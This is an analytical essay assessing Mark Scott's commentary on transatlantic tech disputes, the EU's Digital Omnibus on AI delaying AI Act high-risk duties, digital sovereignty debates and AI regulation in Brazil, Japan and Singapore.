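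The specific trade threats were about laws other than the AI Act. Trump named digital taxes, digital services legislation and digital markets regulations in an August 2025 post quoted by Burwell and Propp. The members of Congress who asked for an investigation in July 2026 named the DMA and the DSA. Greer named only the DMA in his statement and did not mention AI. Brussels had reason to worry that broad phrases such as "digital rules" could cover the AI Act, but a tariff over the AI Act alone was never the most immediate threat.

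One likely reason is that American companies had already paid large fines under competition law, while most of the AI Act's duties had not yet taken effect.

### What the two sides could still do together

In *Can we fix the digital transatlantic relationship?*, the free edition of May 2025, Scott called transatlantic relations on technology the worst he had seen in 20 years. Officials had once known each other well enough to calm a dispute with a phone call, and those networks were failing. A few weeks earlier, in the public summary of *A digital conscious uncoupling*, he had said that policymakers were seriously considering a future without the United States. Readers then asked him where the two sides could still agree, and he suggested three areas:

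- antitrust, because officials on both sides now believed that parts of Silicon Valley had abused their dominance and that only aggressive enforcement, perhaps including break-ups, would help
- child safety online, where the methods differed but the basic aim did not
- technical standards, such as those for mobile networks, which would keep officials and engineers talking while their political leaders argued.

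Scott ruled out a fourth idea popular in European capitals, which was to work directly with US states. California might have been a useful partner on AI standards and data flows. But national governments traditionally deal with each other, and he thought few would openly break with that custom.

Scott considered antitrust the most secure of the three, but it set off the worst confrontation. In May 2025 he noticed that the White House had stayed mostly quiet about the Commission's recent fines on Apple and Meta, and he seems to have read too much into that. American officials could believe that Google had abused its power and still object to a foreign government collecting the fine.

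By August 2026, Scott was more pessimistic. *The EU and US Can't Agree on Tech — or Trust* (Scott, 2026) found plenty of common ground. Meta had reached a settlement in California that resembled the Commission's findings on social media, both sides had won cases over Google's app store, and both needed an agreement on sharing electronic evidence in criminal investigations. Yet Scott called these areas "currently non-starters". He attributed the breakdown in trust more to the White House's failed attempt in early 2026 to annex Greenland, an autonomous territory of Denmark, than to any technology dispute. If he is right, a compromise on the DMA would not by itself restore cooperation.

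### China and the middle powers

Shortly after Trump's election in November 2024, Scott predicted a "digital Cold War". He expected the new administration to be as hostile to China as Trump's first, with more export controls and trade barriers to stop China from leading in AI, electric vehicles and quantum computing. He thought middle powers would have to balance the US stance against their need to deal with Beijing.

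Scott withdrew the forecast in June 2026. Nvidia had lobbied Washington and won permission to ship some of its most advanced chips to China, although American bureaucracy and Chinese reluctance to depend on US chips then held up the sales. Trump had visited Beijing in May, and the two governments had discussed cooperating on AI governance. On 30 May the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said relations were better than they had been in many years. The next day, a unit of the Commerce Department closed a loophole that could have let Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries buy the same kind of chips.

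Scott concluded that American policymakers were less coordinated than he had thought, and he now calls their approach "managed incoherence". This description fits the evidence but is hard to disprove, because both a concession to China and a new restriction would support it.

The change matters to middle powers because they would have known what to expect from a consistent American policy, even a harsh one. Democracies might have agreed to resist Beijing together. Instead, by Scott's count, more than 20 national leaders visited China in the first five months of 2026, and many of them also went to Washington.

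The United States has also pressured these countries directly. In March 2025 Scott predicted that the White House would eventually impose tariffs on a country for acting against an American social media company, and worried that no politician there would defend the rules. Four months later the administration imposed tariffs and visa bans on Brazil over what Trump called "secret and unlawful censorship orders" to US platforms, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2025).

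Scott also advised middle powers not to rewrite national policy to please an ally, citing Britain as his example. In his view, Britain had refused to sign the Paris summit statement because Washington had refused, and had gained little by it. The British government gave other reasons, but later events suggest that staying close to Washington gave it little leeway on digital rules. The two countries agreed a Tech Prosperity Deal in 2025 covering AI research, standards and nuclear energy, and companies announced £31 billion of investment alongside it. Talks on the deal later had to be restarted. Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, reported in October 2026 that they were still stalled over Britain's digital services tax and online safety rules.

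## Why does Scott think Brussels moved from writing AI rules to loosening them?

Scott thinks the Draghi report and the centre-right leaders who now dominate the EU turned Brussels against new digital rules, and that they mattered more than complaints from Washington. This political shift led to the Digital Omnibus on AI, which became law in July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems by 12 or 16 months, depending on the type. Most of the evidence fits his explanation, but he says too little about lobbying by companies.

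### "Make Europe Great Again"

*The European Union's New Take on Tech* (Scott, May 2025) described a change of purpose in Brussels, which Scott called "Make Europe Great Again". He still thought the EU had designed its digital laws mainly to protect people in Europe, but he wrote that senior officials and national politicians were now willing to use those laws, and public money, to favour European companies.

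The programme also included cutting red tape, mainly for small businesses. Looser rules at home and a harder line on foreign companies were therefore both meant to help European business. Scott traced the change to the last phase of von der Leyen's first Commission, before Trump returned to office. He cited politically motivated attempts to use online safety rules against X and TikTok, billions pledged for semiconductors, and a failed effort to build a European rival to the American cloud companies.

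Member states disagreed about how far to go. Officials from many Eastern European and Nordic countries wanted to invest more in technology but keep the market open to outsiders. Many from Western Europe wanted to promote European firms with public funds, regulation and perhaps trade sanctions. Scott expected this dispute to last the Commission's whole five-year term. By March 2026, however, he reported that even firm allies of the United States in Eastern Europe and the Baltics no longer trusted Washington in the short term.

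A week after the May article, Scott applied a similar idea to AI in *A shift away from AI rulemaking*. The full edition is only for paid subscribers, and its public summary says only that governments had moved from trying to regulate AI to wanting to use it for economic benefit and national security.

In November, Scott (2025) returned to the EU's two aims in *Europe's 'Jekyll and Hyde' tech strategy*, which contrasted two events planned for consecutive days. The first was a Franco-German summit in Berlin on digital sovereignty, which would give governments a larger role in technology. The second was a Commission proposal to cut back its digital rules. EU officials said the two went together, but Scott did not believe them, because nobody had worked out what digital sovereignty was for. Paris wanted national champions, while Berlin had traditionally preferred to work with allies. He also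 dismissed rumours that the Commission would shelve parts of the AI Act. He predicted a slower roll-out instead, which the Commission then proposed.

### Three causes

In *Postcard from Brussels*, his free edition of March 2026, Scott attributed the new direction of EU digital policy as a whole to the deregulatory mood that the Draghi report created, the dominance of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), and the ranking of technology below Ukraine and trade.

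The official history supports the first cause. According to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the adoption of the new law, EU leaders called in October 2024 for action on the problems that Draghi and another former Italian prime minister, Enrico Letta, had identified. In November they called for a "simplification revolution". The Commission then set out to cut administrative burdens by 25 percent for all businesses and 35 percent for small and medium-sized ones by 2030. From February 2025 it proposed ten "omnibus" packages, each amending several laws at once, in fields from farming to defence. The AI amendments were part of the seventh.

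Scott thinks Draghi wrongly persuaded Brussels that digital rules were to blame for Europe's weakness. He wrote that Draghi's report made this claim "without much evidence". In *What the European Commission and Civil Society Both Get Wrong* (Scott, 2025), he blamed the lack of a digital single market instead. A Portuguese start-up, for example, still struggles to raise money from an Italian investor and sell to a Swedish customer, because capital markets and labour laws remain national. Draghi also criticised fragmented markets and scarce investment in his report, so he and Scott disagree less than Scott suggests.

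The EPP is von der Leyen's party. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026), from a think tank at the university where Scott is a fellow, reports that many EPP leaders thought her first Commission had regulated too much, especially on the environment. But the party holds only about a quarter of the seats in the European Parliament, so it cannot pass a law alone. One of the two members who steered the AI amendments through Parliament came from the EPP and the other from Renew, the liberal group, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. The "dominance" Scott attributes to the EPP is best understood as the power to set the agenda and find allies for it.

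His third cause, that leaders give technology low priority, is the weakest. It would explain neglect better than a rapid rewrite, and the Council says lawmakers gave the high-risk delay "utmost priority" because the old deadline was so close. Low priority could still matter, because leaders who care more about trade than technology have a reason to give up digital rules for a trade deal, but then US pressure would be part of the explanation.

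### What the Digital Omnibus on AI changed

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed starting the high-risk rules once technical standards and other compliance aids were ready, and by August 2028 at the latest. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. Their negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy (2026). Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council followed on 29 June.

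The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied.

| Rule | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
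| Machine-readable marks from generative AI systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The new timetable lets a company start selling software that ranks job applicants in March 2027 without meeting the high-risk duties, such as checking its training data. Under the original timetable, those duties would have applied from the first sale.

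The company may escape those duties for much longer than the delay. The AI Act exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. The amended text clarifies that the company can also keep selling new copies of the same model. An employer could therefore buy a copy in 2029 that had never met the high-risk requirements. If the company designed the software for public authorities, however, the software must comply by 2 August 2030. A rival that launched a similar product in January 2028 would have to comply at once.

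The 16-month delay lets more products avoid the rules indefinitely. Companies update software constantly, so the effect will depend on which of these updates regulators count as a significant change. Data protection law still applies to all of these products.

Much of the AI Act stayed the same, including its original bans, its duties for general-purpose models and its basic division of AI uses by risk. Lawmakers also rejected or softened some of the Commission's proposals. The Commission had wanted to drop companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI, and leave governments to encourage training. Companies must still take measures to support that understanding, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level of it.

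The exemptions went further for AI in machines, which will mostly fall under a separate machinery law. The Commission must add equivalent safety requirements to that law by August 2028. Lawmakers also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", so a feature that only adds convenience does not make a product high-risk unless its failure would endanger people.

At the same time, the Commission's AI Office gained wider powers. It will supervise most AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. It will also supervise AI built into the largest online platforms, and it can inspect premises and impose fines.

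The bans on sexual imagery were a response to a scandal involving Grok, xAI's chatbot. They cover systems made to produce such imagery and systems that lack adequate safeguards against foreseeable misuse.

Scott supported only part of the proposal. He thought it sensible to postpone duties until standards existed, and he told civil society groups that defending every rule made little sense when authorities barely enforced the existing ones. But he called it "a dangerous overstep" to let companies exempt themselves from the high-risk checks if they believed their systems posed no risk to society.

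He misdescribed that change. *Digital Omnibus*, an analysis by the European civil liberties group Liberties, explains that the original AI Act already allowed some companies to make that judgement about their own systems. The Commission instead wanted to abolish their duty to register such systems in a public database, but lawmakers kept the duty and shortened the registration form.

### US pressure, lobbying or late standards?

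Scott's best-known statement about US influence is about the Digital Services Act (DSA) and does not mention the AI Act. In March 2026 he wrote that the Commission's leaders had heard American attacks on the DSA, but that a change in the EU's "internal dynamics" had caused the retreat from aggressive enforcement.

He had made a similar claim about AI four months earlier, when he wrote in the November article that the Commission's wish to loosen its privacy and AI rules was "driven primarily by internal political and economic pressures" and less by American rhetoric. He gave no evidence for that ranking, but the dates give it some support. EU leaders called for a response to the Draghi report in October 2024, before Trump's re-election. They called for simpler rules three days after the election, well before the US tariff threats of 2025, although that call was about regulation in general.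 The threats could still have influenced which laws the Commission chose to amend.

Liberties disagrees. It attributes the delay to intense lobbying by large technology companies and by governments, naming the United States, Denmark and Germany. Denmark and Germany are EU members, so even this account is partly about internal politics. The Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight* (2025) also mentions demands from industry and member states, trade negotiations and divisions within Parliament as pressures on EU digital rules.

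The disagreement over companies is more serious. Scott's phrase "internal economic pressures" could cover European firms that wanted a delay, but it obscures how hard American companies lobby in Brussels. His November newsletter reported that technology companies had raised their spending on EU lobbying by about a third since 2023, to $174 million a year, but he did not connect that figure to the Omnibus. The figure shows the companies' effort rather than their influence, and they did not get everything they wanted. Industry groups had asked for even later dates, according to the Jacques Delors Centre, and they failed to end the registration duty.

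The EU's stated reason was that preparations were late. A company that follows an official European standard can presume that it complies with the AI Act, but the standards for high-risk systems were not ready. Many member states had also been slow to set up the authorities to enforce the rules. The standards were in fact late enough that by early November 2025 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC had announced exceptional measures to speed up their work, as Uuk (2025) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter*.

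Liberties replies that companies would have had more than two years to prepare. That is a fair answer to companies that had done nothing, but a careful company could still have spent money on a compliance system that didn't match the eventual standard.

Late standards cannot explain the rest of the proposal. The Commission estimated that ending the registration duty would save about €100 per company, or €148,500 a year in total. The Jacques Delors Centre pointed out that the Commission had not considered what information regulators and the public would lose. The Commission also had not carried out a full impact assessment of the package. Scott's explanation, a political campaign against red tape, makes more sense of a change that saves so little.

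Fear of falling behind probably mattered too. In January 2026, Verfassungsblog's *European AI FOMO* argued that fear of missing out on AI was a major force behind the Commission's deregulation. This fits Scott's account of the Paris summit, where Macron and von der Leyen had already promised simpler rules. Late standards gave the Commission a good reason to delay the rules, but it asked for more than a delay because of its growth agenda.

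### The argument over the Euro stack

The other half of the EU's programme is to rely less on American technology. The most ambitious plan for this is the Euro stack, a proposal for Europeans to build and run their own digital infrastructure and services. Scott criticised it in February 2025, in the same edition as his preview of the Paris summit.

Scott criticized Cristina Caffarra, an Italian economist who has advised Apple, Microsoft and Amazon as well as competition authorities. She told an audience in Brussels that "the reality today is that we are a colony" and that Europe had made a massive mistake by putting its energy into regulation. Her supporters argue that as long as American companies run Europe's cloud services, Europe depends on the commercial and political wishes of the United States.

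Scott agreed that relying on a few companies was unwise but had practical objections. The project could cost billions or even trillions of dollars, and he asked who would pay. Private investors had had years to fund it and had not, which left taxpayers. Europeans would then probably pay more for services they could already get. He also suspected that the campaigners' real complaint was that the dominant companies were not European. He doubted that they would object to Meta's power if its headquarters were in Paris. Replacing American giants with French or German ones would leave power just as concentrated.

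Supporters answered the last point by proposing shared infrastructure, preferably built with open-source software that anyone can inspect and reuse, so that no single company could take control of it. Scott acknowledged this but was unconvinced, partly because Europe had already tried and failed to create its own Google. He preferred to combine the best foreign technology with local services.

His point about private investors is weaker than it looks, because he also argues that national capital markets and cautious institutions keep money away from promising European technology companies. The lack of investment therefore doesn't show that the project is bad. His point about price is stronger. Supporters can reply that a more expensive service is worth having if a foreign government might cut off the cheaper one, but they would need to say how much extra that protection is worth.

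Public money already plays a large part in funding European AI start-ups. In March 2026 Scott published a ranking by Leevi Saari, of the University of Amsterdam, of the investors most central to these companies. The French public investment bank Bpifrance came first, and Nvidia, in sixth place, was the only big American technology company on the list. Some officials told Scott that European subsidies might go to old industrial companies that offered poor value, and defence specialists feared that quickly replacing American cloud services would create security weaknesses.

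Later that month, in *Digital sovereignty: Hope versus reality*, Scott published a YouGov poll of just over 1,000 people in each of Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland. About 62 percent thought it was a good idea for governments and businesses to replace American data storage, video calls and payment systems with European ones. Only 49 percent agreed in Poland, which fits the east-west division Scott had described.

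Forty percent said the change was realistic and 41 percent said it wasn't. Scott called the doubters a narrow majority, but they were less than half. The edition carried sponsor's messages from Meta, which could lose customers if Europeans switched.

The Commission has nevertheless moved towards the sovereignty camp. Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance*, a 2026 law firm update, lists a proposed Cloud and AI Development Act alongside the finished Omnibus. The Jacques Delors Centre thinks the two policies conflict, because looser rules in a market that foreign companies dominate may strengthen those companies.

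### "The era of AI regulation is not over"

In his June 2026 review of his errors, under the heading "The era of AI regulation is not over", Scott gave three examples of what he had missed outside the West.

Brazil takes the approach closest to the EU's. Its proposed law would sort AI uses by risk, require companies to assess those risks, and divide supervision among several regulators, but Brazil had not enacted it. Japan relies on research funding, voluntary guidelines and cooperation with companies. Its regulators can issue guidance, ask companies for information and publicly shame those that don't comply, but cannot impose fines. Singapore published a governance framework for agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own, and is working on technical standards that it hopes other countries will adopt. Scott thinks Singapore treats AI rules as a way to promote trade.

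Scott anticipated the objection that his three examples look more like voluntary guidelines than rules, and called it a "fair point". The objection weakens his argument more than he allowed, because none of the examples, as he described them, was a law in force that could punish a company for breaking it. They show that governments outside the West are working on AI policy, but his heading claims more than that.

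Voluntary guidance can still change what companies do. A firm may follow it to avoid bad publicity, win public contracts or prepare for a binding law, and a technical standard can become hard to ignore once customers expect it. But Scott gave no example of a company changing a product because of the Japanese or Singaporean guidance.

South Korea would have been a better example, because it already had a binding AI law. Scott had mentioned that law in February 2025, yet in November he called the AI Act "the world's only comprehensive legislation" on AI. He also overlooked evidence in Brussels when he wrote in June that the EU had "just rolled back" its risk-based approach. Negotiators had agreed a month earlier to keep that approach and add two bans.
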